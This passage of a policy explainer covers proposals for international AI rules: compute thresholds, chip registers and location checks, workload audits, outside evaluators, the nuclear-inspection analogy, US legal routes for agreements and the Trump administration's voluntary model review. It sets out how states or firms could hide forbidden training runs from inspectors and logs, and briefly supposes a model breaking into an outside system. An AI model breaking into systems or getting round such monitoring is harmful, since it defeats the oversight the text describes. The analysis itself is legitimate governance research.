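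States or companies would supply test results, and an agreed body would compare them with the limit. If a model crossed it, the developer would have to stop training it, lock it away or delete it. The September call is much milder. Its signers want an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", so crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting. That may be all that 21 governments could accept, but a company could finish training its next model before the meeting took place.

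### Incident reporting

Incident reporting requires less of governments than limits do, because nobody has to stop building anything. If a company discovers, for example, that one of its models has broken into an outside system, it tells its government what happened and how it responded. The government removes trade secrets from the report and warns other governments, which can look for the same problem in their own countries. With enough reports, researchers can also find patterns that no single company would notice.

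The Paris signers called rapid alert systems essential and recognised the value of sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents", but they committed only to exploring whether a mechanism would help. The September call includes a similar request for shared reporting of serious safety incidents. Meeks and his colleagues had asked for a direct emergency channel between Washington and Beijing.

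Companies have reasons not to report AI incidents, since a report may lead to lawsuits, bad publicity or an inspection by a regulator. Governments may also want to withhold some reports. If a model found a way into a widely used operating system, a report about it could help others attack that system, and an intelligence agency might prefer to keep the information secret. Aviation regulators get pilots to report near misses partly by protecting those who come forward from punishment, and an AI scheme would probably need a similar rule. It would also need a common scale of severity, or one country might report every odd output while another reported only deaths.

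### An institution to run it

International AI rules would need an organization to maintain the standards, receive the reports and call the meetings. At the June lunch, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). The G20 governments created that board in response to the 2008 financial crisis. It has a small staff and cannot fine anyone. Its members review one another, and national regulators apply what the members agree. Governments could set up an AI version fairly quickly, because none would give up much power.

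The September signers urged members of the United Nations to explore a more ambitious body, one that could set standards and enable verification. Foreign inspectors might need a legal right to enter a company's buildings, which a forum for discussion would not give them.

The other big choice is which countries would join. Amodei's coalition would consist of democracies, while on the day of the lunch China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for an AI cooperation organisation open to all countries, according to Quartz (2026). A group of allies could agree on tests and share intelligence, but it would leave the competition with China unresolved. A universal body could in principle address that competition, but negotiations would be much slower. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's coming presidency of the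 G20, which includes both the United States and China.

### How many chips a large training run needs

Verification means checking that the other parties keep an agreement. For a promise to publish test results, reading the results may be enough. A promise not to train a model above a certain size is much harder to check, because any cheating would happen inside a data center, where the machines look the same whatever they are doing. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) and Fortune report that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July stating that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

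Most proposals start from computing power, or compute, because developers need many specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Researchers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A common threshold is 10^26 operations, which California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses to define the models it covers.

Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that only 40% of this capacity does useful work. Each chip then performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). At that rate, performing 10^26 operations in 100 days would take roughly 29,000 chips.

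If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the run needs around 40 megawatts, enough for about 30,000 American homes. A state would struggle to hide such a project from the companies that sold the chips and supplied the power. But it could use 14,500 chips for 200 days, or fewer than 10,000 chips that are three times as fast. It could also hide the run among legitimate work. A one-gigawatt data centre could hold about 700,000 of these chips, and the 29,000 needed for the run would be only 4% of them.

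### Tracking chips and inspecting data centres

Chip tracking starts with a register. Manufacturers report who bought each chip, owners report resales, and inspectors compare serial numbers with the records. Location checks can show when a chip has moved. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond of the message being sent must come from a chip less than about 100 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer without stealing the key.

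Nvidia plans location checks for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, says the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to reveal that a chip meant for Malaysia is in China, which is the main purpose, but not to tell apart two data centres in the same city. The tool covers 100,000 chips, enough for three or four runs like the one above, and Nvidia has given no start date. Location checks also miss Chinese-made chips, older chips without the feature and any chip that stops replying, unless someone goes to look for it.

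Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment, power lines and construction work, but they are much less useful for finding a smaller site inside an old factory or under a mountain. Inspectors can count chips, examine power meters and trace the cables between machines. The cables help show what the chips are used for, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering customers' questions needs only small groups. Inspectors could also make large-scale training much slower by limiting the connections between groups. But operators can recable a hall after a visit, and developers keep finding ways to train over slower connections.

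None of this shows what a chip is computing. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools for checking this aren't ready to deploy, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. He describes himself as a non-expert, but the employees' July letter also suggests this. A shutdown would also end ordinary AI services that millions of businesses use, which makes it hard to win support for such a treaty. With better tools, the data centres could run again under the treaty.

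### Checking what the chips are doing

Workload checks are meant to fill that gap. The operator keeps a log of every job, with a digital fingerprint of the code, the inputs and the results. Later, a verifier picks some jobs at random, runs them again on trusted machines and compares the fingerprints, which would not match if an entry were false. If a forbidden run took 4% of a data centre's chip time, a verifier who checked 100 random slices of that time would have less than a 2% chance (0.96^100) of missing it entirely.

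That calculation assumes that the log covers every chip and that a check always exposes a false entry. A cheater would therefore try to keep some chips out of the log, so a verifier also needs the chip register and some way of monitoring power use or network traffic. Chips can produce slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation, so the comparison needs a tolerance, and a cheater can try to keep false results within it. The operator also has to reveal code and data that are among its most valuable secrets. Verifiers could run the checks on a sealed machine inside the data centre that reports only whether the results match, but both sides would have to trust the machine.

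In a simpler version, proposed by Dean and Larsen (2026) in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, each AI company would log all its chip use and publish the share that goes to making models more capable. In their illustration, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%, and 51% of the company's compute then serves customers. After looking for weaknesses in their own scheme, Dean and Larsen conclude that the basic version isn't robust enough, because a real slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think more auditing could keep the error at about 6%.

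The accounts also depend on what counts as capabilities work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer counting harmless work as capabilities work to leaving real capabilities work uncounted. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but companies could then no longer spend their remaining compute on safety without using up their allowance. Under a narrower definition, reasonable auditors would still disagree about some projects, and a company under pressure would describe its projects so that they didn't count.

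### Evaluators and whistleblowers

People inside a company can notice things that aren't in any log. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents.

The evaluation group METR has already tested how far such access goes. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff saw confidential data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions. A foreign government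 would have to accept the conclusions largely on trust, and would find that harder than METR's American readers do. Pielemeier reports that in September more than 200 academics, evaluators and others signed a letter on the minimum conditions for embedding evaluators, which they wanted standardised and enforced.

Whistleblowers can reveal what evaluators never see, even an entire secret data centre. The governments that signed in Paris promised confidential channels for employees to raise concerns about systemic risks without retaliation. An international agreement could go further by providing financial rewards or asylum. But whistleblowers are least likely to come forward from military programmes in countries that imprison people for leaking, which is where a verifier would need them most. There may also be fewer potential whistleblowers as AI systems do more of the research, because secret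 projects will need fewer people.

Each method misses something, so researchers want to combine them. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), conclude that states could eventually use six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. If each approach had an even chance of missing a violation, and they failed independently, all six would miss it only once in 64 cases. But a state that hides a whole building from inspectors defeats every device they would have installed there, leaving mainly satellites and insiders to detect the violation. Baker and colleagues also warn that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies.

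### When powerful models need less compute

Compute thresholds work only if dangerous models need a lot of compute, and a disclosure on 4 December cast doubt on that. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. In many cases the company used "considerably less", and the figure includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*.

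A ban on training runs above 10^26 operations would therefore have allowed most of the year's Claude models. In the earlier example, a run of 2 × 10^25 operations would need about 5,800 chips for 100 days instead of 29,000. The 2025 proposal for a treaty to postpone superintelligence sets a much lower limit of 10^24 operations, which would take about 290 chips for 100 days. Those chips would fit into roughly ten server racks. That limit would easily cover today's frontier models, but inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites.

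According to backslashN, the disclosure looked like "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute, because unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" still allows for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10^26. The total for one model also excludes the many experiments that taught the company how to train it, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. So limits on a company's total compute, like the one Dean and Larsen propose, would probably remain more effective than limits on a single run. They would be less effective against a latecomer who learns the methods from published research or stolen files and skips the experiments.

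Another option is to measure the model itself rather than the resources used to train it. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and that each commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers often convert loss into perplexity. A perplexity of two means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations.

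A limit on loss would catch a model that became powerful through clever methods instead of more chips. But loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss can have very different abilities. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but he saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss would also be hard to measure under an international agreement, because a verifier would need access to the unfinished model and a secret set of texts to test it on.

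### What nuclear inspection can teach

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and let the agency check it. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. They check whether a "significant quantity" has gone missing, which is roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. The agency sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

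This resembles a register of AI chips in that both depend on scarce physical goods from a few suppliers, and both have inspectors compare the owner's declaration with what they find. The IAEA's history also shows the limits of inspection. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. In response, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. In North Korea, inspectors found in 1992 that the declared plutonium didn't match their samples, but other governments failed to stop the country's weapons programme. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

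The analogy fails because inspectors can measure nuclear material more reliably than AI. Enriched uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can find years later on a cloth wiped over equipment, and reactor fuel is plainly different from bomb material. A chip that trained a forbidden model yesterday can serve customers today with no trace of the change. A thief can also copy a finished model onto a few disks, which is impossible with uranium, and counting the original chips is then useless. Physics fixes the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, but the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls as methods improve, so an AI agency would have to keep lowering its thresholds and persuading its members to accept them.

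An AI agreement would also differ politically from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries, including the United States and China, keep their weapons and required inspections only of the others. It would have to begin with the United States and China, because they have the most capable developers. That would make it more like the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow that Van Hollen's group cited, in which each side inspected the other. Those inspectors mostly counted missiles and launchers, which are much easier to recognise than a training run.

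## The legal forms an agreement could take

Most major arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow were treaties, which a president can join only with the consent of two thirds of the senators present. Trump could make an AI agreement that way, but he has three other routes, and two of them need no vote in Congress. His choice would affect how much Congress learned about the deal and how easily a later president could leave it. The choice would matter less to American AI companies, because any agreement would normally need an act of Congress before it could bind them.

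### The four routes

In international law, "treaty" means any binding agreement between countries. American lawyers usually reserve the word for agreements that go to the Senate. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, cites estimates that more than 90% of binding U.S. agreements have taken another form. Chinese officials might therefore call a deal a treaty even though the Senate never voted on it.

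| Route | Who approves it | Vote needed | Binds the country? | How a later president can leave | Report to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Senate, then the president | Two thirds of senators present (67 if all 100 vote) | Yes | In practice alone, after any notice period; the courts have never settled whether this is lawful | Text and legal basis, in the month after signing |
| Agreement approved by legislation | House, Senate and president | Majority in each chamber, though usually 60 senators to end debate | Yes | Depends on the statute; presidents claim they can leave alone unless it forbids this | Same as for a treaty |
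| Agreement on the president's own authority | President | None | Yes | Alone, after any notice period | Same as for a treaty |
| Political commitment | President | None | No | Alone, at any time | Same, but only for significant texts or those a senior committee member asks about; defence and intelligence texts are exempt |

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, according to the State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of the manual that American diplomats follow. If all 100 voted, 34 could block the treaty, though 60 votes would be enough to approve it if ten stayed away. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so even after the Democrats' victory in November a treaty would need support from both parties. The Senate can also attach conditions, such as its own interpretation of "frontier model", and the president can't ratify the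 treaty without accepting them.

Ordinary legislation gives the House a vote, which it does not have on treaties. Congress can approve a finished agreement this way, as it did in 2020 with the trade deal that replaced NAFTA, or authorise a type of agreement in advance, as it did in 2018 for sharing data with foreign governments. Advance approval might suit AI, because Congress could set out what a testing agreement must contain and let the president sign agreements with countries one by one.

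A president acting alone relies on his constitutional powers, such as representing the country abroad and commanding the armed forces. Richard Nixon's administration ended American participation in the Vietnam War through such an agreement. More recently, the State Department cited only the president's own powers as the legal basis for an investment fund with Ukraine and for the agreement that set up the Board of Peace, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). But the department's manual bars an agreement of this kind if it conflicts with a valid act of Congress. Presidents can also make agreements under an existing treaty, but the Senate has never approved a treaty on AI.

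A political commitment has no legal force, though breaking it can still have consequences. The Helsinki Accords of 1975, which covered borders and human rights in Cold War Europe, are an example. A document's title doesn't determine whether it is binding. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), for an agreement to be binding, the governments must intend to bind themselves, and the text should normally be specific enough for others to judge whether they have complied. The regulation gives a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" as an example of one that is too vague. Ansari's "global framework" to guide AI development is about as general, so a text that only repeated her phrase would probably be a political commitment even if its title were "treaty".

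No court has established when a president must use a treaty. In 2001 a federal appeals court declined to decide whether NAFTA should have been a treaty because it considered this a political question. The State Department weighs eight factors when choosing the form of an agreement, including the risk to the nation as a whole, the effect on state laws, the need for new legislation and the preference of Congress. Mandatory testing of frontier models is a matter for Congress on most of these factors. It would need new legislation and could overlap with California's law on frontier AI. An incident channel would raise few of these problems.

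Presidents have usually submitted arms control agreements as treaties. A 1961 law, as amended, generally stops a president from accepting militarily significant limits on American forces or weapons without a treaty or further legislation. A cap on training runs might come under that law if it covered the Pentagon's own models, while a testing rule for commercial chatbots probably would not. A limit on military AI would not necessarily need 67 Senate votes, since Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement on nuclear missiles with the Soviet Union by ordinary legislation.

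### What the president must report

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 because presidents had made agreements without telling it. Under a 2022 amendment, the State Department must send a monthly report to the party leaders in both chambers and the two foreign affairs committees. The report includes the text of every binding agreement the government signed the previous month and a detailed description of the legal authority for each. Congress could therefore see an AI agreement in time to restrict it before it took effect. The department must also publish most agreements within 120 days after they take effect, but it can withhold classified ones from the public.

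The amendment extended these duties to non-binding texts likely to have a significant impact on foreign policy. The department has reported, for example, a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI. An AI understanding with China would almost certainly be significant enough, but the act exempts non-binding texts made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Because the director of national intelligence leads Trump's new team on advanced AI, an incident channel run by his office might never appear in the reports.

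The reporting rules also have smaller gaps. Federal rules usually excuse the department from sending Congress G20 texts and summaries of high-level meetings if they become public within 30 days. The act requires officials to write down binding oral agreements, but the Congressional Research Service finds no equally clear rule for non-binding ones. If Trump and Xi made a non-binding promise in conversation, there might be no text to report.

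The chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee can require the State Department to report a non-binding text to Congress by writing to the secretary of state, unless the text is exempt. Ansari's letter had no such legal effect. In April 2025 the Senate committee's senior Democrat used this power to request the government's arrangements with El Salvador for detaining people deported from the United States, and the department included the diplomatic notes in its May report. Meeks, the House committee's senior Democrat, could already use it to request an AI understanding with China.

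The reports can be late or incomplete. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office made seven recommendations to the State Department, including that it improve timeliness and completeness. On 31 August a federal judge allowed a lawsuit over late and missing publications to go ahead.

### Why an agreement does not bind a company

An international agreement is a promise between governments. Suppose the United States promised China that no American company would release a frontier model without testing it, and a company then released one untested. The United States would have broken its promise, but the company would not have broken any American law unless Congress had made testing compulsory.

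American courts apply some treaty provisions, called self-executing, without a further act of Congress. These provisions are a poor way to regulate AI, partly because the Senate can consent to a treaty on the understanding that courts will not apply it directly. Lower courts have also concluded that a treaty alone cannot authorize public spending, and have suggested that it cannot create crimes or raise taxes. A testing system would need staff, a budget and penalties, so Congress would have to legislate unless existing law already provided them.

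A president can't bypass this by issuing an order. George W. Bush tried to make state courts follow an international ruling about Mexican prisoners, but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that turning such an obligation into domestic law "falls to Congress". Congress might also refuse to act. In 1796 Alexander Hamilton argued that the House had to fund the Jay Treaty with Britain, while James Madison thought it was free to decide, and Mulligan notes that no court has settled the question. If Congress didn't act, the United States would still be bound by its promises to other countries.

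Existing laws give a president some leverage over companies. In 2023 Joe Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national security, to make developers report their safety test results. Trump revoked the order in 2025. In June 2026 his administration showed that it could cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models, and it could threaten to do the same to a company that refused testing. It could also stop federal agencies from buying untested models. These measures might persuade most large developers to cooperate, but they would not be a general ban on releasing untested models to Americans.

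### One text with three clauses

A hypothetical agreement between Trump and Xi could have three clauses. Each government would use a direct line to warn the other of serious AI incidents. They would exchange methods for testing frontier models. Neither would let a company release a frontier model until an independent evaluator had tested it.

| Clause | Political commitment | President's own authority | Approved by legislation | Treaty |
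|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | President can deliver it | President can deliver it, as a binding promise | Possible, but the vote is unnecessary | Possible, but the vote is unnecessary |
| Exchange of testing methods | President can deliver it for methods the government may share | Same, as a binding promise | Congress can also pay for it and widen what agencies may share | Binding, but new money or powers need a separate law |
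| Mandatory pre-release testing | President can promise only to encourage it or ask Congress for a law | Binds the country to something he can't enforce | One bill can approve the promise and make companies comply | Needs two thirds of the Senate and, in practice, a bill as well |

A president can set up the incident channel with existing staff and money. It needs a secure line, officials to answer it and an order to use it. John F. Kennedy set up the hotline to Moscow in 1963 through a memorandum of understanding, without a Senate vote. But Trump could promise to share no more than his government knew, so the channel would work better alongside a reporting law like the FRONTIER Act.

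The president could also arrange the exchange of testing methods. The Code of Federal Regulations lists continuing technical cooperation, including exchanges of information, among the undertakings that can form a binding agreement. Federal agencies could share their own tests, but they would generally need a company's consent to share its confidential ones, and they would have to obey any law restricting transfers of sensitive technology to China. Congress could forbid the exchange in a spending bill, much as it restricted NASA's dealings with China. When a president's own agreement has conflicted with a federal statute on a matter the Constitution gives to Congress, courts have followed the statute.

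Trump could not make testing mandatory on his own. The federal review of models is voluntary, so in a political commitment he could promise little more than to continue it and encourage companies to take part. A binding promise of mandatory testing, made on his own authority, would be worse because the United States would be in breach as soon as a company refused. China's negotiators would know that he could not require testing and might give little in return.

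A single ordinary bill could approve the agreement, require companies to submit to testing, pay the evaluators and set the fines. A treaty would need 67 votes in a full Senate, and both chambers would then have to pass much the same bill anyway. A treaty might still be worth the trouble if it convinced Beijing that both American parties supported the agreement, but it is a slower and harder way to get models tested than legislation alone.

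Congress could also pass a testing law before any agreement existed. The president would then be promising other countries only what American companies already had to do. The Obama administration similarly defended its power to join an agreement on counterfeit goods partly by arguing that existing statutes let it carry out the terms. Critics replied that a power to enforce a rule at home does not include a power to promise it abroad. Even if the critics are right, the law would make American companies test their models, and Congress could add a sentence authorising the president to make the promise.

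If Trump wanted quick results, he could split the text, signing the first two clauses himself and leaving testing to Congress. China might object if it regarded mandatory testing as the main benefit of the deal.

### A convention that lasted

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a durable agreement can reach private companies. The United States signed it in 1993, and the Senate consented in 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Congress implemented it in 1998 with a law that makes it a crime for individuals to use chemical weapons, requires companies to report on certain chemicals and lets international inspectors into private plants. The State Department recently cited both the convention and the law as authority for new agreements to check how well laboratories analyse chemical samples.

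The reach of a law implementing an international agreement depends on its wording. Federal prosecutors used the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention against a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on the mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor thumb burn. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover such a local crime. Under a law implementing an AI agreement, developers could similarly dispute whether a model counted as "frontier" or whether giving it to a few customers counted as a release. Congress would have to define both terms carefully, even if the agreement left them vague.

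It is hard to know how much of the convention's durability comes from its legal form. The United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, and the American chemical industry supported the convention, so later presidents had little reason to leave. Presidents would have a much stronger reason to leave an AI agreement that slowed the country's leading companies.

### An agreement that a later president abandoned

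Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2016 without asking the Senate or the House to approve it. His administration called it an executive agreement but never publicly explained exactly which powers it relied on, according to Mulligan's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2018). Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, although the agreement's terms delayed the exit until November 2020. Biden signed an order to rejoin on his first day in office, according to ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)*. Trump gave notice again in January 2025. When that exit took effect a year later, the United States became the only country to have quit the agreement twice, according to Schonhardt's *So long, Paris* (2026).

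Even if Obama had sought the Senate's consent to the Paris Agreement, Trump might still have withdrawn from it. He is also leaving the treaty on which it rests, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate approved unanimously in 1992. Trump decided to leave the convention without consulting the Senate, the legal publication Lawfare reported, and no other country has ever left it. The United Nations' official notice, *United States of America* (2026), gives 27 February 2027 as the date of exit.

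Most legal scholars think a president acting alone may withdraw from a treaty if its terms allow withdrawal and neither the Senate nor Congress has limited it, according to the legal site Just Security. The Senate could try to write such a limit into its consent to an AI treaty. But in 2020 the Justice Department advised that only the president can withdraw from treaties and that Congress cannot restrict this power by law. Courts have tended to dismiss lawsuits over withdrawal without deciding who is right.

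Congress has little influence once a president has left an agreement. The day after the Democrats' midterm victory, Representative Sean Casten of Illinois said that 19 members of Congress would attend the UN climate talks in Turkey, according to Al-Monitor's *US lawmakers will go to UN climate talks in Turkey* (2026). They can meet foreign delegations but can't rejoin the climate agreement for the United States.

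A binding agreement can at least delay an exit. The first US withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement took more than three years, long enough for voters to elect a president who reversed it within months. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal offered no such delay because Obama had treated it as a political commitment. Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States would stop carrying it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Decision to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement*. The memorandum his own administration signed with Iran in June 2026 is also non-binding, so his successor could drop it just as quickly. If an AI agreement required a year's notice to withdraw, the other country would have time to respond before American companies were free of the limits, provided the United States kept to them until it left.

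A domestic law normally outlasts the agreement it implements, because a president who withdraws from the agreement can't repeal the law. If Congress had required testing, American companies would normally have to continue testing after the United States left the agreement. But Congress can write a law so that it lapses if the agreement ends, as it did for the trade deals with Australia and South Korea. A similar provision in an AI law would free American companies from testing if China's withdrawal ended the agreement, but it would also let a president end mandatory testing at home by withdrawing the United States.

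## The Trump administration's policy and the arguments over it

By the time Ansari's letter circulated, the Trump administration had opposed global AI rules for more than a year. It wanted to sell American AI to friendly countries and keep the best chips from rivals. At home, it let developers decide whether officials could examine their models before release, though in June it showed that it could force a company to withdraw a model.

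### The 2025 action plan and the United Nations

The White House set out its international policy in July 2025 in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, notes that the plan applies mainly to government agencies rather than companies. One of the plan's three parts, on diplomacy and security, directs officials to help American companies export complete packages of chips, models and software, so that allies build on American rather than Chinese technology. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists export controls, protection of intellectual property and national security screening as the plan's tools against foreign adversaries.

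The plan supported cooperation among like-minded countries, but it said too many efforts by bodies such as the United Nations and the G7 had led to burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct or standards influenced by Chinese companies. A framework among allies could fit this policy, but one that included China would be much harder to reconcile with it.

At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The panel writes reports and has no power over any country, so the United States evidently objects to more than binding rules.

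Trump himself had sounded more open the day before Kratsios spoke, when he told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. That is fairly close to the leadership Ansari later asked for, except that AI would be used to check compliance rather than being inspected itself. When Trump returned to the United Nations a year later, he rejected limits on AI development.

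### How the voluntary review works

Trump's main domestic measure on frontier AI is Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had invited top AI executives to a signing of a nearly identical draft in late May, then abruptly postponed it. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

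*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in full in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to design the review, which starts with a classified test of how well a model can attack or defend computer systems. The agencies set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models meet it and are therefore "covered frontier models". The definition depends entirely on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

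A developer that wants to take part can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. If the model does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". A company that offered only two days would still comply with the order. The order requires protection for the company's secrets but does not specify whether officials get a version without the usual refusals.

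The government and the developer then choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to let the people who defend banks, power grids and similar systems use a powerful model before criminals can. Anthropic was already doing something like this with Mythos. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had limited the model to a small group, including big technology companies and banks, and said on the day Trump signed the order that it had added another 150 organisations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step.

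The biggest gap is that the order gives nobody the power to delay or block a release after a worrying result. It also rules out using the review to create a mandatory licensing system. Officials could warn the company, help it find a fix and start repairing vulnerable government systems, but the company could still release the model. Other governments have no part in this process, even though they may have to defend their own systems against the same model.

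The administration has stronger powers outside the review. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Because the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality, it had to disable both models worldwide within hours. It restored Mythos 5 to some trusted partners on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

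This account comes from the August letter by five Democratic senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), who described the security concern as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model past its safeguards. OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after talking to the administration. A developer that has seen officials disable a competitor's product may find it hard to refuse a voluntary review.

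### The dispute over the unpublished framework

The order's 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later, the White House announced that the framework for the review was finished but wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The administration had classified the benchmarks and thresholds, but not the framework itself. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

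On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the White House's AI framework. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, described them as coming from both left and right, and they range from the Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) helped to lead, they accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security reasons, but said it had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They warned that a process known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models, and said Congress needed to see the process before writing its own rules.

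There is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but no good reason to stop a small company from reading the procedure for submitting a model. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open-source models were largely absent from the preview. Staged access is also a particular problem for them, because anyone can copy an open model once it is released.

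CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 6 October, when Gold covered the two senators' questions about industry influence. The secrecy also matters for diplomacy, because if Trump wanted other countries to adopt American testing methods, he would have to show them at least some of what he was withholding from Congress.

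### Trump on guardrails and the accord of 29 September

Trump repeatedly rejected new guardrails in September. On the 29th, at the launch of a government chatbot, he promised that the government wouldn't limit AI development. He said he would "never stifle the growth" of a technology he expected to matter more than the industrial revolution (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The same day, he told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

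He then met more than 30 technology leaders at the White House and announced an agreement with some of them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls the same document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which is developing its own models, did not sign, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

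The accord has fewer than 400 words and sets out four layers of control for each company. First, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and includes ensuring that models don't break into other systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

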